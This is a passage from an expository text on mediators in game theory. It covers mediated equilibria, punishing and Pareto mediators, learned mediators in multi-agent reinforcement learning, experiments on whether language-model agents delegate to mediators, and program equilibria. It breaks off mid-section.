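Adding a mediator to a game produces a new game, called the mediated game. Each agent keeps its old actions and gains one more, which is to delegate. Before anyone chooses, the mediator publishes a plan that covers every group of agents that might delegate. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (2009), write the plan as a collection of probability distributions ψ, one for each possible group T. If exactly the agents in T delegate, the mediator draws their joint action from ψ(T), while the outsiders play whatever they have chosen. Agent i then expects

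Σ ψ(T)(joint action of T) × [i's payoff from that joint action and the outsiders' actions],

where the sum runs over the joint actions open to T. The plan is a mediated equilibrium if delegating is each agent's best choice when all the others delegate.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call this mediator minimal because an agent can communicate only its decision to delegate. Other mediators have more information, and *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, 2007) compares mediators that have different information. Information matters in matching pennies, for example, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A mediator that sees an outsider's coin before playing for its client wins every time, but one that cannot see the coin can count on winning only half the time.

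A mediator can reproduce any correlated equilibrium by drawing from the same distribution as the correlation device and, if one agent leaves, continuing to play for the others as before. Some mediated equilibria cannot be turned into correlated ones, because a mediator can also change how it plays for the remaining agents when one leaves.

### The shared pool with a mediator

Suppose the mediator for the two firms' computing pool publishes the following plan. If both agents delegate, it yields for both. If only one delegates, it claims for that one. The mediated game is then:

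| | B Claims | B Yields | B Delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A Claims** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A Yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A Delegates** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B delegates, A gets 6 by delegating too, 2 by staying out and yielding, and 0 by staying out and claiming. The same holds for B, so delegation by both is an equilibrium. Each firm then gets 6, compared with 5.25 under the best correlation device. This works only if the mediator claims on behalf of a lone delegator. If it yielded instead, the other agent would stay out, claim the pool and collect 7.

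The old equilibria remain alongside the new one. If A claims without delegating, B does best to yield and take 2, since delegating would jam the pool, and A, which gets 7, has no reason to switch. The mixed equilibrium also remains, because delegating pays exactly as much as claiming when the other agent never delegates. Each firm therefore has a reason to announce, early and credibly, that its agent will never delegate, and the firms may end up in a dispute over whose agent gets to refuse to delegate.

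An agent can sensibly delegate without much confidence that the other agent will too. Delegating never earns less than claiming without the mediator, so the only other option to consider is staying out and yielding. Suppose the other agent delegates with probability d and otherwise stays out and claims. Delegating then earns 6d on average and yielding earns 2, so the agent should delegate if d is above 1/3, which is half the confidence that claiming required in the original game.

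But under this plan, one mistake can leave both firms with nothing. If A's agent tries to delegate but its message gets lost, and the agent then claims, the mediator claims for B as well. If this happens one time in eight, each firm's average falls from 6 to 5.25.

The same plan works in the social dilemma, where no recommendation can help. When a jam gives each agent 3 instead of 0, an agent that leaves gets at most 3, so both agents prefer to delegate and get 6. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) applies a version of the plan to the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while its partner gets 0. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a lone delegator, so a player that leaves gets at most 1. In both games, however, it is still an equilibrium for both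 agents to stay out and get the bad result.

Tennenholtz also describes a reliable third party that only promises payments and never acts for the agents. In the shared-pool game, it could promise A 3 units if both agents claim and promise B 2 units if both yield. Claiming is then best for A and yielding is best for B, whatever the other does. A therefore claims, B yields, and neither payment falls due. The third party has settled who goes first without paying anything, but it can do this only when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. To get both agents to yield, it would have to pay each of them more than 1 unit in every period, whereas the mediator achieves that outcome without payments.

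### Agreements that groups cannot break

With more than two agents, several might leave the mediator together. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their plans together in a way that makes every member better off. Few ordinary games have a strong equilibrium, but many more have what Monderer and Tennenholtz call a strong mediated equilibrium, which applies the same test to the game with a mediator. The plan for the shared pool passes this test because no outcome gives both firms more than 6.

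Their main results concern symmetric games, in which all agents have the same options and swapping two agents' roles just swaps their payoffs. If such a game is also balanced, a mediator can reach the highest possible total payoff and withstand deviations by any group. Balanced means, roughly, that the total can be divided so that no group could secure more for its members by acting alone. If the game is not balanced, a mediator can still reach the highest total and withstand deviations by groups of up to k agents if k! (1 × 2 × … × k) divides the number of agents. With six agents, that covers groups of up to three. With five, it covers only single agents, although a particular game may allow larger groups. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament, with 120 members, would be safe against groups of five.

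Symmetry helps because the mediator can pick the best outcome for the whole group and then assign the roles at random. Davis and colleagues give an example that could describe a computing cluster. Ten jobs can each run on machine L or machine R. A job on L is delayed by 1.1 however busy L is. Jobs on R have no delay if at most nine use it, but if all ten do, each is delayed by 1. R always delays a job less than L would, so all ten use R and the total delay is 10. No correlation device can change this, because a job advised to use L would still have a shorter delay on R.

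A mediator can send one job, chosen at random, to L and the other nine to R. This lowers the total cost to 1.1, and each job's expected cost is 0.11. If one job withdraws, the mediator sends the other nine to R, so the job that left has a cost of at least 1. The job sent to L could still lower its cost by switching, but it agreed to delegate before it knew which machine it would get.

Random assignment works less well when the jobs differ in size. Suppose two agents, one with a job of size 1 and the other with a job of size 2.41, share two machines. Delay on the fast machine equals its total load, and delay on the slow machine is 3.83 times its load. Total delay, weighted by job size, is lowest when the small job runs on the slow machine, where its delay is 3.83. But the agent with the small job can do better by rejecting the mediator and using the fast machine, where the delay is never more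 than 3.41. Giving that agent sole use of the fast machine some of the time would persuade it to accept, but would add as much weighted delay as it saved. The best mediated equilibrium therefore has about 21% more weighted delay than the best arrangement. Davis and colleagues show that this is the worst case for two jobs on two machines when delay is proportional to load. If delay can grow in other ways and jobs differ in size, there are games in which a mediator does no better than the best Nash equilibrium.

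### Improving on what the agents would have done

The plan for the shared pool punishes an agent that leaves. When an agent does stay out, the punishment can also harm the agents that carry it out. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a restaurant booking platform. If one diner chooses a restaurant without the platform's help, a punishing mediator sends everyone else to the same restaurant. That diner probably doesn't get a table, and neither do most of the others.

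Their alternative, the Pareto Mediator, asks each agent for two things: the action it would take by itself and whether it delegates. Call the list of submitted actions s. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator looks for a new list s′ that solves

maximise Σ uᵢ(s′) over the agents i that delegate,

subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every agent i that delegates, and s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every agent j that does not.

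Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff. The mediator maximizes the delegators' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than if nobody had delegated. If fewer than two agents delegate, it leaves the submitted actions unchanged.

With two players, submitting an action and delegating is never worse than taking that action alone, so game theorists call delegating weakly dominant. If the other player stays out, delegating changes nothing. If the other player also delegates, the constraint rules out a loss. McAleer and colleagues also prove that any pure equilibrium in which both players delegate has a total payoff at least as high as that of any pure equilibrium of the original game.

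Suppose both agents in the shared-pool game submit Claim and delegate. Without the mediator, they would jam the pool and get 0 each, so every other outcome satisfies the constraint. The mediator picks the outcome with the highest total payoff by yielding for both agents, which gives each firm 6. Neither agent can gain by changing its submission or by withdrawing.

However, the guarantee does not determine which action an agent should submit. If A submits Claim and B cautiously submits Yield, their starting payoffs are 7 and 2. No other outcome gives A at least 7, so the mediator keeps this one, even though both agents delegated. The design is also no safer than the punishing plan in this game. An agent that submits Claim and delegates still gets 0 if the other stays out and claims, and a punishing mediator would also play Claim on its behalf, because that is the harshest action available.

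With three or more agents, an agent can do better by staying out than by delegating. The constraint compares the result with what would happen if nobody delegated, but an agent deciding whether to join cares about what the others will do if it doesn't. Suppose three firms can each maintain a shared cooling system. Doing maintenance costs a firm 3 and gives each of the three firms a benefit of 2, so no firm does it alone. If all three delegate, the Pareto Mediator has all of them do maintenance, and each gets 6 − 3 = 3. If one firm stays out and does nothing, the mediator still has the other two do maintenance, because they each get 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 0. The firm that stayed out gets 4, so each firm would prefer to be the one that stays out.

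A punishing mediator would stop all maintenance as soon as one firm left. The firm that left would get 0 instead of 4, so all three would delegate and the total payoff would be 9. Under the Pareto Mediator, two firms delegate and one stays out, for a total of 6. But if a firm stays out by mistake, the total is 6 under the Pareto Mediator and 0 under the punishing one.

### Tests of the two designs

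McAleer and colleagues ran simulations of both mediators in which the agents learned by trial and error. In the one-round games, the agents mostly repeated what had worked best so far and sometimes tried something else.

In games with random payoffs, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto Mediator when there were two players with two actions each, but it fell further behind as the number of players or actions grew. In games with many actions, very few agents delegated to the punishing mediator.

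In a matching game, each agent picked a partner, and two agents earned a reward if they picked each other. The Pareto Mediator paired delegators who had no match, while the punishing mediator broke up any match between a delegator and an outsider. Agents earned much more with the Pareto Mediator, and the gap widened as the number of agents grew, because chance matches are rarer in larger groups.

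The restaurant game tested what happens when a mediator misjudges the agents' preferences. It used Yelp reviews of 300 Massachusetts restaurants, each with room for 1 to 10 parties, and the mediator relied on predicted ratings. When the predictions matched the diners' true preferences, the Pareto Mediator did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a restaurant. In another version, private tastes that the platform could not see outweighed the predictions, and the diners tended not to delegate. Total payoff was still higher than without a mediator, and much higher than under the central planner, which often sent people to restaurants they did not like.

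Voluntary delegation therefore limited the damage from a bad model of what people want. The guarantee that no delegator ends up worse off depends on the mediator's own estimates, so delegating is not safe if those estimates are wrong. The simulated diners learned this over many rounds, but an agent that delegates only once, on something important, would not have that chance.

The last test, Cleanup, was a social dilemma that unfolds over time. Two agents eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river, and each would rather eat than clean. At the start of each episode, each agent could delegate all its moves for that episode. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards rose well above their levels without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. Usually one agent tried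 delegating while the other did not, which led to a punishment that hurt both. The average reward was about the same as without a mediator, and the lower reward was much worse.

These results come from learners that have to discover the value of delegating by chance. An agent that can read the published plan could work out that delegating is beneficial if the other side does it too. The Pareto Mediator's advantage also depends on the game, and it was small in the random games with two players and two actions, which most resemble the shared pool.

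### Which outcomes can a mediator reach?

A mediator has two advantages over a correlation device. Agents commit before they know which action they will have to take, and the mediator can respond when one of them leaves. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) separates these two advantages.

Suppose first that the mediator cannot respond when an agent leaves, so the others do what they would have done anyway. Each agent then applies the regret test that Fang and colleagues' coordinator used, and delegates if no fixed action would give it a higher average payoff. An outcome that passes this test for every agent is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a mediator could make every round a tie, with each of the three ties equally likely. Neither agent could do better on average with a fixed action, so both would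 delegate. An agent that was only advised to play rock would know that the other was about to play rock too, and would switch to paper.

When each agent has only two actions, this test is no weaker than the obedience inequalities, so committing early adds nothing in the shared-pool game. A mediator that cannot respond to departures can get each firm at most 5.25 in that game, the same as the correlation device. The extra 0.75 comes entirely from the mediator's threat to claim if a firm departs.

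If the mediator can use any response, including threats that would hurt the agents carrying them out, it can reach every outcome that gives each agent, on average, at least what that agent could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. The table shows the highest total payoff in the shared-pool game and in the social dilemma made from it.

| Arrangement | Shared-pool game | Social dilemma (a jam pays 3, 3) |
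|---|---|---|
| Agents choose independently | 9.33 | 6 |
| Private recommendations | 10.5 | 6 |
| Delegation, no response to departures | 10.5 | 6 |
| Delegation with punishment | 12 | 12 |

The Pareto Mediator falls between the last two rows in strength. With two agents, if one leaves, the mediator withdraws the improvement and lets the submitted actions stand, but it does not punish the agent that left. This is enough to reach 12 in the social dilemma.

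Punishment also makes bad outcomes possible. In the shared pool, a firm can guarantee itself only 2, by always yielding. A mediator could let A claim in every period, leaving B with the 2 it could get by not delegating. Or it could jam the pool 60% of the time and yield for both agents otherwise. Each firm would then average 2.4, so delegating would still be better than not delegating. But the total of 4.8 is far below the 9 that the firms get at either pure equilibrium. Poor advice can also do harm. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) cites a two-player game with two strategies per player in which the worst correlated equilibrium has twice the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium.

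### Games in which delegation changes nothing

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg take a regulator's point of view. The intermediary might be a cartel or a platform that raises prices, so they ask which games have only one possible outcome, whatever the intermediary wants.

For its outcome to withstand a mediator that can punish, a game needs two properties. Each agent must have an action that guarantees it a certain payoff whatever the others do, and the outcome in which all agents play those actions must have a higher total payoff than any other, though the agents' payoffs may need rescaling first. Any other outcome then gives at least one agent less than its guarantee, so that agent refuses to delegate to the mediator. A dominant action for each agent is not enough, because in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is always best for each player, yet a punishing mediator can still bring about cooperation.

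In their example, two drivers can each pay 10 to park or risk a fine at one of ten spots on a ring road. An inspector starts at a random spot, goes round the ring and fines only the first offender. To make paying the best choice whatever the other driver does, the fine would have to exceed 100, because a driver parked in the spot the inspector reaches just after another offender's is caught only one time in ten. But any fine above 20 stops the drivers from using an intermediary to avoid paying. If both break the rule, they lose more than 20 between them, so at least one would have done better to pay.

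More games have a single outcome when the mediator cannot punish. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 1. Each gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total effort, and its own effort is subtracted from its payoff. In equilibrium each exerts effort of 1/4. A mediator that cannot punish cannot reduce this waste. The same is true of any two-player contest that divides a fixed prize and has a strict pure equilibrium, meaning one in which a player that changes its action alone ends up worse off. A mediator that can punish could hold both efforts near zero by threatening to exert heavy effort against a rival that stopped using it. The shared pool has three Nash equilibria even without a mediator, so it does not have a single outcome under either kind.

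### Computing the best plan

For a game with one round, finding the mediator's best plan is a linear program, as it is for a correlation device. Instead of the obedience inequalities, the mediator's program has a single condition for each agent, which is that the agent's average payoff must be at least its guarantee. The number of joint actions is again the main obstacle.

Games with several moves are harder because agents learn things as they play and the mediator has to decide how to use what they report. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) shows that the difficulty depends largely on the mediator's memory. In a correlated equilibrium of such a game, the device uses only its exchanges with the agent it is currently advising. Finding the best equilibrium of this kind is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is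 known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the mediator instead remembers what every agent has told it, a linear program can find the best plan in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game's full tree of possible histories, though that tree can be enormous. This result also covers mediated equilibrium, in which agents decide at the start whether to delegate.

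The method adds the mediator to the game as an extra player and searches for the strategy that best serves the mediator's goal, provided that no agent gains by lying or disobeying while the others are honest and obedient. In one ridesharing game with about 230,000 possible endings, the programs for the best correlated equilibria ran out of memory. The programs for a mediator with full memory took between 0.2 and about 12 seconds when agents could withhold information but not lie, and ran out of memory when agents could lie.

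The linear program stays small partly because it covers only one deviating agent at a time. The resulting plan does not specify what the mediator should do if two agents leave, so whoever runs the mediator would have to add rules for that case.

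## Do AI agents delegate to mediators, and does it help?

In a game with many moves, the designer may not know a good plan for the mediator in advance. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) let the mediator learn its plan by trial and error while the agents are also learning. Each agent has its own neural network, learns only from its own rewards, and can choose whether to join the mediator. The mediator's reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents that join.

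In the prisoner's dilemma without a mediator, both agents learned to defect more than 99% of the time. When a mediator was available, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate when both agents were clients and to defect when only one was. Defecting is the best move for a lone client, so nobody had to program the mediator to punish an agent that didn't delegate.

### Keeping agents willing to join

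With three agents, the same mediator has the Pareto Mediator's weakness. It contributes for two clients even when the third agent stays out, so each agent would prefer to be the only one to stay out. The public-goods game in this study is the shared cooling system from the previous section with all payoffs divided by three. An agent gets 1 if all three contribute, and 4/3 if it stays out while the other two contribute. In the experiment, agents joined about two-thirds of the time.

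Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two conditions. Let C be the group of agents that joined, and let Vᵢ(C) be the total reward agent i can expect when that group has formed. The conditions are:

average Vᵢ(C) ≥ average Vᵢ(C without i), for each agent i that joined,

average Vⱼ(C with j) ≥ average Vⱼ(C), for each agent j that stayed out.

Under the first condition, joining never costs a client anything on average. Under the second, no outsider profits from staying out. The conditions use averages because an agent decides before it knows who else will join. When the mediator learns how to act for agent i, it maximises

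(sum of the clients' rewards) + λᵢ × (i's reward) − Σ λⱼ × (outsider j's reward).

Each weight λ grows while its condition fails and shrinks when the condition holds with room to spare.

In the three-agent game, the best plan under these conditions is to contribute with probability 3/4 when exactly two agents have joined. The outsider's expected payoff is then 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator learned a probability of 0.77. If one firm in the cooling example stayed out by mistake, this plan would give an average total payoff of 4.5, compared with 0 under the punishing plan and 6 under the Pareto Mediator.

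The conditions mattered even more in larger groups. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without the conditions | Mediator with the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

In the two larger games, each agent receives only a fifth of a unit for every unit contributed, so a group of clients gains from contributing only if it has more than five members. Without the conditions, agents joined too rarely to form groups that large.

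The first condition also protects an agent when sacrificing its payoff would raise the total reward. In another game, the second of two agents could make such a sacrifice, which gave the first agent 5 and left the second with 0. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 2, and mutual defection gave each 1. Without the conditions, the mediator mostly chose the sacrifice, and the second agent almost never joined. With them, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both agents joined at least 98% of the time. The total reward was about 4.35, out of a maximum of 4.5 for any mediator that both agents would willingly join.

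That ideal plan would mix the two outcomes evenly, giving the first agent 3.5 on average and the second only 1, which is what the second would get if both defected. An agent can therefore be willing to delegate and still receive almost none of the gain.

How long agents committed for mattered at least as much. In a ten-turn public-goods game with three agents, when agents could join or leave every turn, the mediator with the conditions reached 0.48 and the one without them reached 0.15. When agents joined for the whole game, the figures were 0.99 and 0.96. A longer commitment lets a good turn later make up for an agent's bad one, but it also prevents the agent from leaving when the mediator starts to treat it badly.

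Ivanov and colleagues chose games in which the best joint outcome is obvious, so that the only difficulty was getting agents to join. Their training method also uses every agent's observations and rewards, which rival firms might not want to share.

### A mediator that only decides who leads

A mediator can have much less power than this. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) studies games in which one agent, the leader, moves first and the others respond. The mediator chooses the leader at each step but otherwise leaves the agents to act for themselves. It aims to maximize the lowest total payoff among the agents.

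Their version of Chicken has the same payoffs as the shared-pool game. If the leader goes straight, it gets 7 and its follower gets 2. If it swerves, the payoffs are reversed, and if it brakes, both get 6. Over four steps, two selfish leaders taking turns would get 18 each, while leaders that always braked would get 24. To make braking worthwhile, the mediator records past payoffs and gives fair leaders more chances to lead. That incentive disappears at the last step, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer rewards between agents when the game ends.

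With both two and four agents, this mediator reached the fairest possible result in Chicken and came close in a prisoner's dilemma. It did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders, or a vote. The vote often failed because selfish agents did not agree on a leader. Without the threat of transfers, some leaders defected at the end.

The result is weaker evidence about the shared pool than the matching payoffs suggest. In this version of Chicken, a follower brakes whenever the leader does, but in the shared pool, an agent that saw the other yield would claim and get 7 instead of 6. The agents cannot refuse the mediator's choice of leader, so the study does not test whether they would delegate. The method also assumes that leading is an advantage, which is not true of every game.

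### Language models that design their own mediators

The agents in both of these studies learned by trial and error over many rounds. A language model can instead read a description of the mediator and decide at once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first test of mediation with language models, and compared mediation with three other ways of sustaining cooperation.

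They used six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model had to maximise its own points. The researchers matched every model with every other, and with copies of itself, in four social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the lower one takes business from the higher
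- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- a public-goods game with three players

The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, so that models could not just repeat a textbook answer.

In the mediation condition, each agent first proposed a mediator by writing a short table of the actions it would play for its clients, depending on how many there were. For the shared pool, a good table would be "one client: Claim; two clients: Yield". The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. The researchers held a vote because offering several similar mediators would have created a new coordination problem over which one to use. Finally, each agent either delegated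 to the winning mediator or chose its own action.

Contracts went through the same steps, but a contract set payments between the players for each action and took effect only if everyone signed. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners and saw their new partner's recent history, either alone or with the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

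The table shows average payoffs, where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
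| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In theory, mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in these games, so the differences in outcomes come from how the models handled them. More information about reputation made outcomes slightly worse.

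Contracts outperform mediation almost entirely because of the public-goods game, the only game with three players. An agent in that game gets 1.5 if all three contribute, but 2 if it keeps its money while the other two contribute. A mediator following a fixed table must therefore not contribute when only two agents delegate, so cooperation requires all three to delegate. If each agent independently delegates 80% of the time, both agents delegate in 64% of two-player games, but all three delegate in only 51% of three-player games.

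Contracts also divided the gains less evenly than mediators did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.86 with mediators and 0.56 with contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, because it collected payments from other players. A mediator of this kind cannot move money from one user to another. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged less than it would have received if nobody had contributed, although its results varied greatly between runs.

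### Which models failed to delegate

Under most of the proposed mediators, it would have been an equilibrium for every agent to delegate. This was true of 80 to 89% of proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and the rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public-goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed to meet this condition in both of the latter games, as did Qwen3-30B's in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public-goods game. One good proposal is enough if the other agents recognise it, and at least one proposal usually won everyone's approval, except for mediators in the public-goods game and contracts in the trust game.

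The larger problem came after the vote, when GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate even to the winning mediator. They scored only 0.24 and 0.58 under mediation, while the other four set-ups scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best action but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. Both models signed contracts more reliably than they delegated, which helps explain why contracts did better in a mixed group.

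Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned the most. The simulation starts with equal shares of all six set-ups. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current mix gain share from the rest. The last column of the table gives the average payoff in the final mix, which the researchers could not calculate for reputation. The payoff was about 1.00 under mediation and contracts. With no mechanism, it fell towards zero, because models that sometimes cooperated lost share to those that never did.

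The models do not learn during this simulation. In it, models that handle mediators well earn more for their users, so competition should favour them. But a firm whose partner still uses a weak model gets the lower result of a mixed group until that partner switches.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they delegated because it raised their own payoffs. GPT-5.2 sorted the reasons they gave, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium. Concern for the group's total payoff was rare. This matters when agents serve different users, because the mediator does not depend on their concern for the group.

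### The missing coordination games

Tewolde and colleagues also tested one game in which cooperating is already an equilibrium, a stag hunt where each player gets 5 if they hunt together. The average payoff was 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.96 and 4.89 with the two kinds of reputation. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the social dilemmas.

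This makes sense because a player in a stag hunt only needs to be confident that the other will cooperate, and a record of past cooperation can provide that confidence. Contracts seem to have added complexity without much benefit for the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged 3.53 with contracts, about the same as with no mechanism. After selection, the average reached 5.00 even without a mechanism. So strong models may have little need for a mediator when players only have to coordinate on an outcome that is best for both.

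The study's mediators play the same action for every client, so they could not help in a game where agents must do different things, and the study includes no such game. Playing the same action works for the shared pool, where the best outcome is for both agents to yield. It would not have helped the Claude agents that all fixed the same compiler bug while trying to compile the Linux kernel, because the mediator would have sent them all to the same bug. A mediator for that job needs to tell its clients apart and assign each a different task. Such a mediator is not hard to build, but the experiments with language models do not include one.

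*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of games. It turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 written scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The games include Chicken, the stag hunt, a pure coordination game, and the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one.

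Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, each playing against itself. Without any intervention, the models made the choice that was best for the group about 80% of the time in the coordination game, 77% in Chicken, 57% in the stag hunt and only 47% in the battle of the sexes. The low figure for the battle of the sexes suggests that a third party might be most useful there. Agents that agree on the need to match but disagree about how could each propose a mediator, then vote on the proposals and break ties at random. Cobben and colleagues also tried five interventions, of which mediation did best, improving socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31%.

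### Newer models, and models as mediators

The models in Tewolde and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models are now in use. The two that had trouble delegating were the oldest and the cheapest, so newer models will probably delegate more reliably. Newer models still seem to need some mechanism to cooperate in a social dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, and all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

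That study also compared its similarity scores with the mechanisms from Tewolde and colleagues' work, and the scores ranked among the top three. Six of the nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating as the score rose from 0 to 100%. But GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Cooperation was also much harder to get with more than two players. A mediator's published plan gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate regardless of how it thinks about copies of itself.

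In all these experiments, the mediator never makes a mistake, cheats or breaks down, and a payoff of 1.00 reflects those conditions. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the mediator is a few lines of code that count the clients correctly, receive every message and carry out the winning table exactly, and each agent can read that table before deciding.

A language model could be a more flexible mediator because it could handle situations that a table doesn't cover. Research so far has mostly used language models as facilitators instead. *ProMediate* (2025) evaluates models that step into a negotiation between several parties to bring out disagreements and guide the discussion towards a resolution, and *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) deals with models that learn to facilitate group tasks. A facilitator leaves every decision to the parties, so it cannot commit to acting differently if one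 of them walks away. No published experiment appears to have let agents hand their decisions to a language model that then acts for them. Those agents would have to predict how the model would treat them, because they could not read its full plan in advance as agents could in the experiments described earlier.

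## Can agents bind themselves to each other without a third party?

A shop that advertises "we will match any competitor's price" makes a conditional commitment, because its promised price depends on what others advertise. The shop still sets its own prices instead of delegating them to a third party. AI agents that could make such promises might get the same results as they would with a mediator, without handing over their decisions.

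### Programs that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. The program can read the other player's program as text before it picks an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player gains by submitting a different program.

Suppose the two firms that share a computing pool both submit the program "Yield if your code equals mine, otherwise Claim". The texts match, so both agents yield and each firm gets 6. If firm A submits anything else, B's program claims and A gets at most 2, so neither firm gains by switching. The same pair of programs works in the social dilemma. The mediator for the shared pool relied on the same threat, but here each firm's own program carries it out. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*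 (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.

With more than two players, the program also stores a punishment for each player who might submit something different. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can support any outcome in which the players act independently, possibly at random, and each gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Like a punishing mediator, they can support the outcome in which both firms yield, but also the one in which A always claims and B always yields. The original game's equilibria all remain, because programs can ignore what they read.

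*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result, for two players, to outcomes that need a joint lottery. In one of its games, a player who presses its claim while the other gives way gets 10, and the other gets 0. If both press, each gets 2 on average. If they randomise independently, the best equal payoff is 3.125 each, but with a lottery over who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

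The players can run this lottery without an outsider. Each submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, a fixed rule adds the two numbers, drops the whole part of the sum, and uses the remainder to draw an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, both players use their fallbacks, each chosen to hold the other to its guarantee. If a player picks its number evenly at random, the remainder is also evenly random, whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. Both numbers must stay hidden until both are submitted. The players can use sealed envelopes or a cryptographic method in which each publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell which, but the player who made the number can easily prove it afterwards.

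Promises can also carry information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that lies in one of three places and takes two people to dig up. One player lives at the first place, the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at home. If they cannot talk, they find it at most two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that each can make either a "stubborn" promise to stay home or a "flexible" promise to join a stubborn partner, or to go to the third place if the partner is also flexible. Each player makes the stubborn promise only when the treasure is at home, so they always find it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* covers private information more generally, and gives examples where promising to reveal information conditionally makes an efficient outcome possible but revealing it unconditionally does not.

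### One extra space

Comparing two texts takes almost no computing power, but the arrangement fails if they differ at all. In the shared pool, if an engineer at firm B adds a single space to the program, the texts no longer match, both agents claim, and both firms get 0, which is less than the 4.67 they average at the mixed equilibrium. In the social dilemma, the same mistake would only return the firms to the 3 each they would have had without programs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy arrangement fragile and thinks it unlikely to occur in practice. Two firms with different suppliers would first have to agree on the exact text, and if they can do that, they have already solved most of their problem.

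### Cooperation by proof

One repair is for each program to respond to what the other does, regardless of how the other is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this with programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. For the shared pool, such a program would be: "Search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that your program yields against mine. If there is one, Yield. Otherwise Claim."

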